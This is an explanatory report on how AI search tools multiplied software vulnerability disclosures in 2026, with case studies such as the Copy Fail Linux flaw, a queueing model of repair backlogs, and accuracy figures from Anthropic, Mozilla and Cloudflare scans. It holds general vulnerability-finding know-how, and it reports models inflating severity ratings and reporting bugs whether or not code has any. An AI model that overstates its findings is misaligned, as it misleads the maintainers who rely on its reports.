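# When AI exposes hidden flaws faster than society can repair them

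## What a hidden flaw is and why so many surfaced in 2026

A hidden flaw is a weakness in a system that nobody able to fix it knows about. Software contains many, because programmers keep building new code on top of old and can test only a fraction of the ways the parts interact. A software flaw that an attacker can use to do harm is called a vulnerability. For decades most vulnerabilities stayed hidden because finding one took a specialist a lot of time. In 2025 and 2026 AI systems became able to do much of that work, and the number of vulnerabilities made public more than doubled within a year. Repair still depends heavily on people and procedures that predate the change.

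Hidden flaws exist outside computing too. In 1978 the structural engineer William LeMessurier calculated that the Citicorp Center, a Manhattan tower he had helped design, was weaker against winds striking its corners than he had believed, partly because the builders had bolted joints he expected them to weld. The tower had been that weak since it opened the year before, but once he knew, crews had to hurry to reinforce the joints before a hurricane struck. They welded at night, and the public learned of the flaw only in 1995.

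A system's latent stock is all the latent flaws in it at a given time. Nobody can measure that stock directly, because a flaw its owner could count would no longer be latent.

### The life of one vulnerability

Copy Fail is a vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. Three independent, routine improvements to the kernel between 2011 and 2017 combined to produce it, according to *A critical Linux kernel vulnerability that remained hidden for nine years*. The last of them, meant to speed up encryption, introduced the vulnerability. From then on, anyone with an ordinary user account on a Linux machine could overwrite four bytes of their choosing in the kernel's in-memory copy of any file they could read. Some of those files are programs that run with full administrative rights, so a short script could take over the whole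 machine.

Nobody reported this flaw for about nine years. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel*, Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, then found it with Xint Code, his company's AI tool for analysing source code. HackingPassion's *Copy Fail Linux kernel CVE-2026-31431*, a personal blog and so a weaker source, says the scan took about an hour and started from an observation Lee gave the tool. If that is right, the discovery depended on both Lee's expertise and the tool's analysis of the code.

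The finder of a suspected vulnerability has to check that it is real, usually by building an input that triggers the flaw, and whoever receives the report has to check again. Triage means checking whether reported flaws are real and deciding which to fix first. Most of this work falls to maintainers, the people or teams responsible for a piece of software, who are often unpaid volunteers.

Lee reported Copy Fail privately to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026. Reporting a flaw privately and allowing time for a fix before publishing the details is called coordinated disclosure, and the agreed period of secrecy is called the embargo. UCLA's *Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability Copy Fail* (2026) gives the dates that followed. On 1 April the developers added a patch (a software change that removes a flaw) to the main version of the kernel. On 22 April the vulnerability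 received its identifier, CVE-2026-31431. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is the public entry, with a standard identifier, for one disclosed vulnerability. The details were published on 29 April, 37 days after the report.

Up to this point the procedure had worked roughly as it should, but installing the fix was the weak point. Most people get their kernel from a distribution such as Ubuntu or Debian, which packages Linux and sends out updates, rather than directly from its developers. When the news broke four weeks after the patch, some distributions still had no fix, and FOSS Force's *Is It Panic Time?* (2026) describes download servers so slow that a request for the list of updates timed out. Within a day, a working exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to break in, was on the public site GitHub. UCLA was already passing on reports of attacks on 30 April, and the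 US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed them a day later, according to Nandi's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026). The major distributions did ship the fix, but attackers reached some of their users before it did.

In the stricter sense, a zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a patch exists. Copy Fail was not one, although press reports called it that, because the kernel patch came first. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large number of websites, do fit the definition. Together called PHP2Shell, they became public in October 2026 and let an outsider run commands on a web server. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit them to 17 October, four days before the patches.

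PHP2Shell also shows why it matters who knows about a flaw. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that a small team of PHP maintainers had known of the bug two years earlier. During those two years, the bug was no longer latent. It was part of the backlog, the flaws that someone responsible for them knows about but has not yet fixed. Better search tools would not have helped, because the maintainers already knew about the bug.

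### Why flaws used to stay hidden

Security researchers have long had automatic tools for finding flaws. Fuzzers feed a program malformed input until something breaks, and static analysers scan source code for suspicious patterns. Both produce long lists of possible flaws, many of them false alarms. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities, notes that human experts still had to sort those lists, prove that a flaw was real and repair it. The amount of code they could review was limited because there were never many such experts and each could read only a certain amount.

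HackingPassion reports that Zerodium, a broker that bought undisclosed vulnerabilities until it went quiet in 2025, listed prices of up to $500,000 for a high-quality flaw of Copy Fail's type. Comparing that price with a scan of about an hour gives a rough idea of how much easier it has become to look for such flaws, though this is only one case and the hour doesn't include Lee's preparation.

The rules for handling flaws were based on this scarcity. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder commonly gives the maintainer 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public. This is sensible only if nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime, which was true for a long time. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. Spread evenly over the year, that is a chance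 of roughly 1.4% during a 90-day embargo. But in October 2026, three separate parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and attackers were trying to exploit it before the embargo ended. One case is not enough to estimate a new rate, but such a case looks very unlikely under the old one and is what one would expect if many people now point similar tools at the same code.

Scarcity did not mean safety, because an attacker can know all about a flaw that is hidden from its owner. Lbath and colleagues cite an older measurement in which zero-day attacks went on for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed the vulnerability. But scarcity kept such cases few and the flow of reports slow enough for maintainers to handle.

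### From Big Sleep to the autumn of 2026

The change took about two years. In November 2024 Google described Big Sleep, an AI agent (a language model that plans and carries out a task by itself) that had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. In August 2025 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced the results of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between systems that find and patch flaws automatically. The organisers had planted flaws in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, but by then such systems were also finding and fixing real ones. Lbath and colleagues conclude that by October 2025 agents had found, proved and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. This matters for the argument over what changed in 2026, because the basic ability existed before that year's most famous model.

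In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and restricted the model to selected partners. Giving a capable AI model to selected users first and to others later is called staged release. Defenders hope it will give them lead time, the months between their first access to a capability and attackers' access to a comparable one. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a strong open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. Once such a model is released, its developer cannot restrict it to partners.

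By then, the people repairing flaws were under strain. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly update for July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch what Mythos had found, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). PHP2Shell followed in October and set off mass patching around the world, according to *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026). In mid-November, a serious flaw surfaced in Java, another language that large companies and governments depend on. That same week, Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency had outages. Hendrix and Faler take the outages as a sign that hurried patches were breaking things. That is plausible, but outages happen for many reasons, and a cluster in one week is weak evidence of a common cause.

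Hendrix and Faler also counted at least 25 names for the surge in discovered flaws, among them "vulnpocalypse", "bugmageddon" and "patchpocalypse". Lindsey Cerkovnik, then a branch chief for vulnerability response at CISA, objected in August that flippant names make a serious threat harder to act on, and that such talk makes it sound unsolvable.

### How many, and how many because of AI

The public list of CVE records is the best available measure of how many flaws surfaced. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 new records for January to October 2025 and 89,749 for the same months of 2026. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. Hendrix and Faler cite a report in The Register that the year's count passed 100,000 on 13 November. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) gives full-year totals of roughly 40,000 for 2024 and 48,185, then a record,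 for 2025. It also includes a mid-2026 forecast, from an international association of security response teams, of about 66,000 for the full year. By Lbath and colleagues' count, the total had already passed that by the end of September.

Google's threat intelligence group, which counts disclosures differently, recorded 5,045 in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). The two series should not be mixed, but disclosures at least doubled during the year in both.

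The evidence on how much of this is due to AI is much weaker. An AI system appears as the finder in 2,290 records from the first ten months of 2026, up from 268 in all of 2025. That is between 2.4 and 2.8% of the records in each quarter. Nobody has an upper estimate, and these figures are a minimum because most records don't mention the tool and only 43% of those from 2026 credit any finder.

APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from the body that manages internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, lists several other reasons for the count to rise: the organisations that issue CVE records have been working through backlogs, GitHub publishes more security advisories, and there is more software every year. Many open-source projects are also getting sustained attention for the first time. More CVE records can therefore mean better record-keeping as well as more discoveries. Lbath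 and colleagues trace two thirds of the increase to six issuers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft.

Still, bookkeeping alone doesn't explain the details well. The number of records that companies and projects issue for their own software grew by a factor of 2.8 in 2026, after six years in which it never grew by more than a factor of 1.3. These organisations had always had full access to their own code, so access cannot explain the jump, but a new way of reading the code could. Finders with no earlier credit received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025, as one would expect if a tool had begun to substitute for experience. Serious bugs at least ten years old were also found 6 to 11 times as often per month between July and October as in 2025, although researchers know the age of only 2 to 3% of bugs outside the Linux kernel. Together, these changes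 make AI a likely cause of a large part of the increase, but any specific percentage would be a guess.

### Between discovery and repair

A flaw is gone once someone has found it and everyone has installed the fix. Making flaws easier to find should therefore make the world safer eventually, provided that new code does not introduce flaws as fast as old ones disappear. In the meantime, the backlog grows wherever reports outpace remediation capacity, the number of flaws for which people can write, test and install fixes in a given time. That capacity has no obvious reason to grow as fast as the number of reports.

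Finding flaws more easily makes software safer only if the flaws are then fixed. Someone must confirm each flaw, report it to those who can fix it while keeping it from those who might exploit it, write a patch that works, and get the patch onto machines whose owners may not know they are running the software. A delay at any of these steps leaves the flaw open while more people know about it than before it was found.

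## Why cheap discovery produces a backlog, and whether it ends

A team that can fix 15 flaws a month can keep up with ten reports a month but falls behind at a hundred. How long the backlog lasts depends on where the extra reports come from. Old flaws may eventually run out, but programmers add new ones as they write code. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) combines both sources in a mathematical model that treats hidden flaws as a stock that fills and drains, and repair as a queue.

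### Stock, arrivals and capacity

Faghani writes U for the latent stock. New flaws enter it at an introduction rate η (eta) when programmers release code, update a component or change a configuration. Flaws leave it when someone discovers them, at a rate d, or when the team happens to rewrite or retire the code that contains them, at a rate χ (chi). The stock therefore changes over time as

dU/dt = η − d − χ.

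The discovery rate, d, depends on how hard people search and on the stock of flaws left to find, U. Let λ (lambda) be the share of that stock that ordinary search finds in a month. It rises with search effort, the quality of the tools and the amount of code outsiders can reach. AI multiplies this share by k, so d = kλU.

Only a fraction θ (theta) of the discoveries are actionable, meaning valid and worth fixing. These arrivals, a = θkλU, join the backlog B. The team removes flaws from the backlog up to its remediation capacity μ (mu):

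dB/dt = a − min(B, μ).

Over a period short enough that the stock of flaws, U, hardly changes, the backlog stays under control if θkλU is smaller than μ. A team can therefore absorb an AI factor, k, of up to μ/(θλU). This limit is inversely proportional to U, so a team with a thousand old flaws can absorb only a tenth of the improvement in search that an otherwise identical team with a hundred can.

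For the backlog to end, average arrivals must stay below average repair capacity over the long run. Nobody can keep finding flaws faster than programmers introduce them, so once the old stock has been found, arrivals settle at or below the introduction rate, however large k is. Faghani distinguishes a temporary shock, caused by the old stock, from a permanent floor of arrivals, caused by new code. Most older models of flaw discovery had no such floor because they assumed a fixed number of flaws. That assumption suits a program released once and left alone, but not one that changes every week.

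Capacity could grow along with k, since AI can write patches too. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, explain why this doesn't happen by itself. They split the cost of an accepted fix into the costs of flagging a suspected flaw, checking it, preparing a patch, and having maintainers review and release it. Language models have made flagging cheap, but the cost of checking is the number of suspected flaws times the hours each one takes times an hourly wage. A tool that flags twice as many suspected flaws without finding any more real ones doubles the cost of checking.

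### A worked example

Suppose programmers add ten flaws a month to a product and people find 1% of its latent flaws a month. Suppose also that every discovery is actionable and no flaws disappear by accident. The stock of latent flaws then settles at 1,000, where people find ten a month, as many as programmers add. If the team can fix 15 a month, it has no backlog and some idle time. It can absorb an AI factor of up to 1.5, which would initially raise discoveries to 15 a month.

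Now a new tool makes search ten times as effective. Reports jump from ten a month to a rate of 100, then fall as the stock drains. After t months they arrive at a rate of

10 + 90e^(−0.1t).

The ten are flaws from new code. The other term is the old stock running down from 1,000 towards 100. If the team works at full capacity throughout, the backlog is

B(t) = 900(1 − e^(−0.1t)) − 5t.

The backlog peaks after about 29 months, when arrivals have dropped to 15 a month and about 705 flaws are waiting. It clears after about 180 months, or 15 years. The table compares this case with one where the team has twice the capacity and one where the tool is weaker.

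| AI factor k | Capacity per month | Peak backlog | Month of peak | Month backlog clears | Flaws latent in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | about 705 | 29 | about 180 | 100 |
| 10 | 30 | about 400 | 15 | about 45 | 100 |
| 3 | 15 | about 270 | 46 | about 131 | 333 |

Doubling the capacity from 15 fixes a month to 30 lowers the peak by less than half but clears the backlog four times as fast. Flaws from new code take up ten fixes a month, so only the capacity beyond those ten reduces the number of old flaws. A team with a capacity of 15 has five fixes a month to spare, and a team with 30 has 20. The better tool exposes 900 old flaws, which take 180 months to fix at five a month and 45 months at 20. With a capacity of 11, fixing them would take 75 years. With a capacity of ten, the backlog would climb to 900 and stay there.

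Small losses of capacity therefore make the backlog take much longer to clear. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. At that rate, 15 fixes a month remove just under 14 flaws. Spare capacity falls from five flaws a month to about four, and the backlog takes almost 230 months to clear instead of 180.

The backlog peaks at only 270 with the weaker tool (k = 3), but the total number of flaws in the product, latent and known, falls no faster. While either backlog lasts, the total falls by five a month, since programmers add ten flaws and the team removes 15. After 29 months the product has about 855 flaws in both cases. About 150 are latent and 705 known with the strong tool, compared with about 613 latent and 242 known with the weak one. A policy that slows discovery leaves more flaws hidden for longer, so it helps only if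 hidden flaws are safer than known ones. They are safer if attackers can't find them, but if attackers have the same tool, the team is better off with the longer list, because it can at least choose which flaws to fix first.

### Overloaded triage and attacks that spread

A backlog does more harm when the team picks the wrong flaws to fix. Faghani measures the load on triage as L, the number of actionable arrivals divided by the number the team can assess, and sets the quality of triage at

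Q = 1/(1 + γ(L − 1))

whenever L is above 1, where γ (gamma) stands for how badly the team copes with overload. With γ = 1, a team that can assess 20 reports a month and gets 100 works at a fifth of its normal quality. The formula for exposure, meaning the risk from unfixed flaws, has Q in the denominator, so each waiting flaw then counts five times as much. Faghani counts only actionable reports in the load, although someone has to read the worthless ones too. The formula probably understates the overload for any project that receives many false reports.

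A flaw is dangerous from the day attackers have a working exploit until the day the fix is in place. If an exploit takes 40 days to build and a fix takes 60, the flaw is dangerous for 20 days. If AI lets attackers build the exploit in 10 days, the flaw is dangerous for 50 days, even though defenders work as fast as before.

The capacity μ stays fixed in these equations, but overload can reduce it. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes Lorenzo Stoakes, a Linux kernel developer at the chip designer Arm, who announced in November that, because of the volume of AI-generated submissions, he would generally stop reviewing code outside the areas he maintains. In the worked example, a drop in capacity from 15 to 12 would lengthen the time to clear the backlog from 15 years to more than 37.

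The last part of the model concerns attacks that spread between systems, as when an intruder uses a stolen administrator password to enter other machines. Faghani borrows a threshold from epidemiology. An intrusion dies out if each compromised system leads, on average, to less than one further compromise before someone contains it. Otherwise it spreads by itself. The condition for dying out is κρ(M) < δ. M is a table of how easily an intrusion passes between each pair of systems, and ρ(M), its largest eigenvalue, is the factor by which one round of spreading multiplies the intrusion. κ (kappa) scales the overall strength of spreading, and δ (delta) is the rate of containment. Unfixed flaws make every system easier to enter, which raises ρ(M), so a network that could once contain an intrusion may be unable to after its backlog grows. The result holds only if intrusions spread much faster than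 the backlog changes.

Faghani then simulated 260 connected systems over 70 time steps, with AI factors from 1 to 10. To compare defences, Faghani used a factor of 8 and a network in which a few hubs connect to many other systems. Doubling the repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.657. Weakening the links between systems by 60%, for example by restricting which machines can reach each other, gave 0.828. Both together gave 0.623. In these published figures, faster repair gave a much lower risk score than weaker links, and adding weaker links to it lowered the score only slightly. This contradicts the abstract, where Faghani writes that weakening links can work better than faster repair in networks with hubs.

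The result may come from the simulation's formula for susceptibility, which is how easily a system can be entered. One unfixed flaw gives a system 42% of the maximum susceptibility and five give it 94%, so removing a flaw helps a lot when a system has one or two but hardly at all when it has 20. The average backlog in these runs was below one flaw per system. An organisation with dozens of unfixed flaws on each machine might well gain more from weaker links than from removing flaws.

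Faghani calls the simulation synthetic and its results qualitative, since no parameter comes from measurements of a real organisation. The simulation also doesn't test the epidemic threshold, which depends on how fast compromised systems recover, because the published update rule gives them no way to recover. The link between arrivals, capacity and backlog is much better supported, because it follows almost directly from counting the flaws that arrive and the flaws that get repaired.

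### Whether the old flaws run out

The backlog in the example ends because searching uses up the old stock of flaws. Researchers have disagreed for two decades about whether this happens in real software. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005) compared discovery data for individual software releases with a standard curve from reliability research. The curve assumes that a release starts with N flaws and that people find a fixed share b of the remainder in each period, so the discovery rate falls as Nbe^(−bt). The example's term 90e^(−0.1t) is this curve with N = 900 and b = 0.1. Rescorla could not rule out a constant discovery rate over long periods. A constant rate would mean that the stock was so large that years of finding and fixing flaws made no visible difference to it.

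That mattered for whether a finder should report a flaw at all. Once a flaw is public, attackers use it against everyone who hasn't installed the fix, at a cost Rescorla calls C_pub. If the finder stays silent, there may be no cost, unless an attacker finds the same flaw, with probability p. In that case there is the extra cost of the secret attacks that come first, C_priv. Reporting pays off only if

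p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

At RAND's estimated rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within ten years, p, is about 44%. Reporting would then be justified only if secret attacks did at least 1.25 times as much damage as public ones. Cheap AI search raises p. As p approaches 1, reporting is justified if secret attacks do any damage at all, so the case for silence disappears even if the stock of flaws never runs out. Rescorla also assumed that researchers find flaws in no particular order, and noted that rediscovery would be much more likely if they tended to find them in the same order. Similar AI tools may produce such an order, as the three reports of one PHP flaw suggest.

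Studies of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code, found evidence that the stock of vulnerabilities does shrink. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) found signs of depletion. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) followed 15 versions over seven and a half years and found strong statistical evidence of a decline, though it began later and was slower than Ozment had first estimated. In the last version studied, 61% of the code dated from before the study period, and 62% of the reported vulnerabilities had been present when that period began.

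Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure with age, although developers weren't necessarily writing safer code. This fits Faghani's distinction, since the stock of old flaws shrank while new code kept adding new ones.

All these studies measured what people could find with the tools of their day. A falling discovery rate can mean that few flaws are left, or only that few are left of the kind those tools detect. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found long-lived bugs in OpenBSD, according to Pesoli and colleagues, so the software with the best evidence of depletion still held flaws that decades of auditing had missed. A better tool can therefore start a new temporary shock in code that seemed to have few flaws left.

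Lbath and colleagues describe the disagreement using the security writer Bruce Schneier's question of whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, each fix noticeably reduces what attackers can use, whereas if they are plentiful, attackers can just find another. People who forecast that the surge of 2026 will end once AI has gone through the existing code are assuming that vulnerabilities are sparse.

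The early months of a surge look almost the same whether the stock of latent flaws is small or large. Suppose the product in the example has 100,000 latent flaws instead of 1,000, and people find 0.01% of them a month instead of 1%. Reports still rise from ten a month to 100 when the new tool arrives. After a year, the small stock yields about 37 reports a month and the large one about 99. With capacity to repair 15 flaws a month, the backlog peaks after 29 months for the small stock and after about 240 years for the large one.

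To learn whether the supply of bugs is running out, someone would have to search the same code with the same effort for a year or more and see whether they find fewer. The raw number of reports can't show this, because in 2026 the tools kept improving and more people used them. Lbath and colleagues see no sign of exhaustion in the code whose age they could determine, where severe bugs at least ten years old are still being found several times as often as in 2025. That is evidence against an early end to the surge, but rapidly growing search would produce the same pattern for a while even if the supply were finite.

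Even a finite stock of flaws doesn't guarantee that defenders will gain an advantage. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that when attackers and defenders both invest more in finding flaws, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later. As a simple illustration, suppose each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other, and defenders fix whatever they find. Attackers can then use the flaws that they find and defenders miss, which are a share p(1 − p) of the total. Out of 1,000 flaws, that is about ten when p is 1%, 250 when p is 50%, and ten again when p is 99%.

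In this calculation, a high level of search helps defenders only if they fix more than half of the flaws they find. If they fix only half, more search never helps them, and attackers can use about 500 of the 1,000 flaws when p is 99%. Attackers and defenders who use similar tools will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders, but only if they fix what they find.

### Signs of a peak in November 2026

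On 8 November, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, passed on a claim that fixes for one part of the kernel were now coming in faster than new reports (Torvalds, 2026, *Linux 7.4-rc2*). The claim came from Alexei Starovoitov, the lead developer of bpf, the part that runs small programs in a protected environment. Torvalds wrote that most other areas probably hadn't reached that point. He said the tide "may" be starting to turn, but added, "Don't hold your breath." Some press reports based on the post were much less cautious and suggested that the worst was over. Slashdot quotes The Register, a technology news site, as writing that, according to Torvalds, the worst of the "patchpocalypse" may be behind us.

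In the model's terms, Starovoitov claims that arrivals in one part of the kernel have dropped below the rate of repair, so its backlog is shrinking. That can happen because the old flaws are running out or because the developers are fixing more. The same post lists 40 changes by Starovoitov alone, so extra repair work may explain a good part of the change.

The kernel as a whole kept receiving large numbers of fixes. Torvalds had called this "the new normal" in August, according to Slashdot's *AI Reviews Bring 'New Normal' to Linux Release Candidates*. Release candidates, which are test versions, usually get smaller as the final release approaches. *Linux Kernel 7.4 RC4 Released* (sk, 2026) reported that the 22 November candidate was unexpectedly large, and *Linus Torvalds lanza Linux 7.4-rc5 con una avalancha de correcciones* (González, 2026) reported that the next one again brought an "avalanche"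 of fixes.

These numbers don't contradict Torvalds, because a team working off a backlog also produces many fixes. In the worked example, the team keeps fixing 15 flaws a month for more than twelve years after the backlog peaks. A high number of patches can mean that the backlog is growing or shrinking. Telling which requires comparing patches with new reports, and Torvalds had that comparison only for bpf.

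CVE records, by contrast, were still rising in October, when they reached almost four times the January figure. They cover far more software than the kernel, but they lag behind discovery. Copy Fail, for instance, received its identifier 30 days after Lee reported it. Some of October's records therefore describe flaws found in the summer, and a fall in discoveries that began in October might not show up until the winter. Large companies were also still fixing more flaws with each update. Microsoft's monthly update fixed 622 in July and 974 in September, according to Slashdot. The evidence up to November supports the claim that one part of one project may have passed its peak, but not the same claim about software in general.

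### Flaws in new code

Even if the old flaws run out, new code will keep adding more, and AI now affects that inflow too because it writes a growing share of the code. The inflow is the amount of new code multiplied by the number of flaws per line. If AI doubles the amount of code and the flaws per line stay the same, the ten new flaws a month in the worked example become 20. With a capacity of 15 repairs a month, the backlog never clears and eventually grows by five a month. With a capacity of 30, it still clears, but after 80 months instead of 45.

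The amount of new code is growing. Programmers added a record 19,671 changes to Linux 7.4 during its merge window, the two weeks in which the kernel accepts new features, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). AI may not be the only cause. Many developers expect 7.4 to become a version with long-term support, which gives them a reason to get their work in on time (Rudra, *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge*, 2026). Some of the changes also fix existing flaws.

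Flaws per line are much harder to measure, because nobody knows how many flaws new code contains until people have searched it for years. For each version of OpenBSD, Ozment and Schechter counted between 0 and 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines of added or changed code. They expected these figures to rise as people found more. A better search tool would raise them further, even if the code were no worse than before.

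AI can also reduce the inflow of new flaws. A flaw that an AI reviewer catches and a developer fixes before release adds to neither the latent stock nor the repair backlog. Safer programming languages also reduce the inflow. Lbath and colleagues report that adopting languages that prevent memory errors helped cut the share of such errors among vulnerabilities in Android, Google's phone operating system, from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. A falling share doesn't establish that the total number of flaws fell, but it does show that the mix of new flaws can change a great deal within six years.

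For a team with little spare capacity, preventing flaws helps as much as fixing more of them. In the worked example, cutting the inflow from ten flaws a month to five doubles the spare capacity from five to ten, just as raising the capacity from 15 to 20 would. Cutting the inflow also halves the number of flaws that remain latent in the long run, which extra repair capacity can't do.

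## What AI searches find, and how often they are right

In Faghani's model, how much work a new search tool creates for a repair team depends on θ, the share of the tool's findings that are valid and worth fixing. For language models, that share used to be low. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read its riskiest code, but so many findings were false that wider use was impractical, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The models have since improved, and developers have built software that lets them run a program to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

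### How an agent searches code

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses the model to search for vulnerabilities. Researchers put a program and its source code in an environment with no internet connection and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, forms a hypothesis about where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test the hypothesis. If the hypothesis fails, the model revises it and tries again. It finishes by either reporting that it found nothing or describing the flaw, with evidence that the flaw is real and steps to reproduce it.

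The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that processes data from the internet might get a 5. Many copies of the model then search in parallel, each in a different file so that they don't all find the same flaw. Finally, another copy reads each report and checks whether the flaw is real and important enough to pass on.

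Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of web applications, uses more stages. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a single agent searching 100,000 lines of code usefully covers about a tenth of a percent of what it should examine. Cloudflare therefore runs around fifty agents at once, each looking for one kind of flaw in one part of the code. A separate agent, which can't report flaws of its own, then tries to disprove each finding, because a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. If a flaw is in shared code, another agent checks whether data from outside can reach it, since an attacker can't use it otherwise.

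### Why memory errors are easiest to confirm

A program makes a memory error when, for example, it writes past the end of the space it reserved or uses memory it has already given back. Languages such as C and C++ allow these errors. AddressSanitizer checks a program as it runs and stops it when one occurs. If an agent finds an input that triggers AddressSanitizer, the error is real, however the agent came to suspect it. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and that all 112 were real.

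A missing permission check doesn't make a program crash, and the program does exactly what the programmer wrote. For example, a company's website might show any employee an invoice that only the accounts department should see. To recognise the flaw, an agent has to know who should see the invoice, and that rule may exist only in a design document or a developer's memory. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview finds flaws of this kind too, but concede that they can't confirm them nearly as reliably as memory errors. A perfect score on memory errors is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on permission checks.

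Even for memory errors, the high accuracy depends on running the test. Cloudflare saw more false alarms in projects written in C and C++ than in safer languages such as Rust, probably because C and C++ allow memory errors and so have many more places where a model could wrongly report one. A crash also doesn't show how dangerous a flaw is. Mozilla generally rates a bug as high-severity based on the type of crash, without building an attack to see whether anyone could exploit it, because it would rather spend the time finding and fixing more bugs.

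### Anthropic's scan of open-source projects

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects with its Mythos Preview model. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), named after the programme that gave selected partners access to the model, reports the status of the findings as of 22 May.

| Stage | Findings | Why the number falls |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | |
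| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | The model considers the rest less serious |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | Reviewers had not reached the others |
| Real | 1,587 | Reviewers rejected 165 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | Reviewers rated 493 as less serious |

Only the last two drops measure accuracy. They mean that 90.6% of the reviewed findings were real and 62.4% were both real and serious. Six outside security firms did nearly all the reviewing, and Anthropic did the rest.

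Anthropic applies the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and expects nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. That is reasonable only if the 4,450 unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones. They may not, because Anthropic sends the findings it considers most severe to reviewers first. Without any assumption about the unreviewed findings, the number of serious vulnerabilities among the 6,202 could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544. This calculation excludes the 16,817 candidates that the model rated less serious. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, cautions that many of the 23,019 candidates may not be confirmed when checked. The scan can't count the flaws the model missed, so it doesn't measure the latent stock.

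By 2 November the number of candidates had grown to 37,966, according to Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard for the programme. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. That rate covers findings of every severity from several Claude models, so the rise from 90.6% isn't evidence that the searches became more accurate.

The count of "real" bugs also includes ones that others had already reported and ones that maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Neither kind gives a maintainer a new flaw to repair, so θ is probably below 94.2% among the reviewed findings.

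The model's severity ratings are less reliable than its claims that a bug exists. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's rating for 89% of 198 findings. But in the May scan, reviewers kept the high or critical rating for only 69% of the findings they confirmed as real. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers may have a motive to play down flaws in their own work, but they know best how people use the code and which parts an outsider can reach. A team that schedules repairs by the model's ratings would probably treat many minor flaws as urgent.

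### Firefox and Cloudflare

In Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. It rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. These bugs are stronger evidence than the candidates in the open-source scan because the code's maintainers accepted and fixed each one. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Fuzzing and other conventional methods found around 37 of the 423, which is also more than the total for a typical month of 2025.

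Anthropic points out that 271 is over ten times as many bugs as Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The comparison overstates the model's contribution, because Mozilla had meanwhile built its own search system and learned how to use it. Most of the 271 bugs also wouldn't be enough by themselves to take over a browser, since an attacker usually has to get through more than one of Firefox's layers of defence. Mozilla found many attempts in the agents' logs that had failed because its developers had earlier changed the design to block a whole class of attacks, instead of fixing individual flaws.

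The Firefox figures also show that CVE records are a poor measure of how many bugs were found. Mozilla grouped 316 bugs that its own staff and tools had found in version 150 under three CVE records. A company that issued one record per bug would have added 316 records to the public count for the same work.

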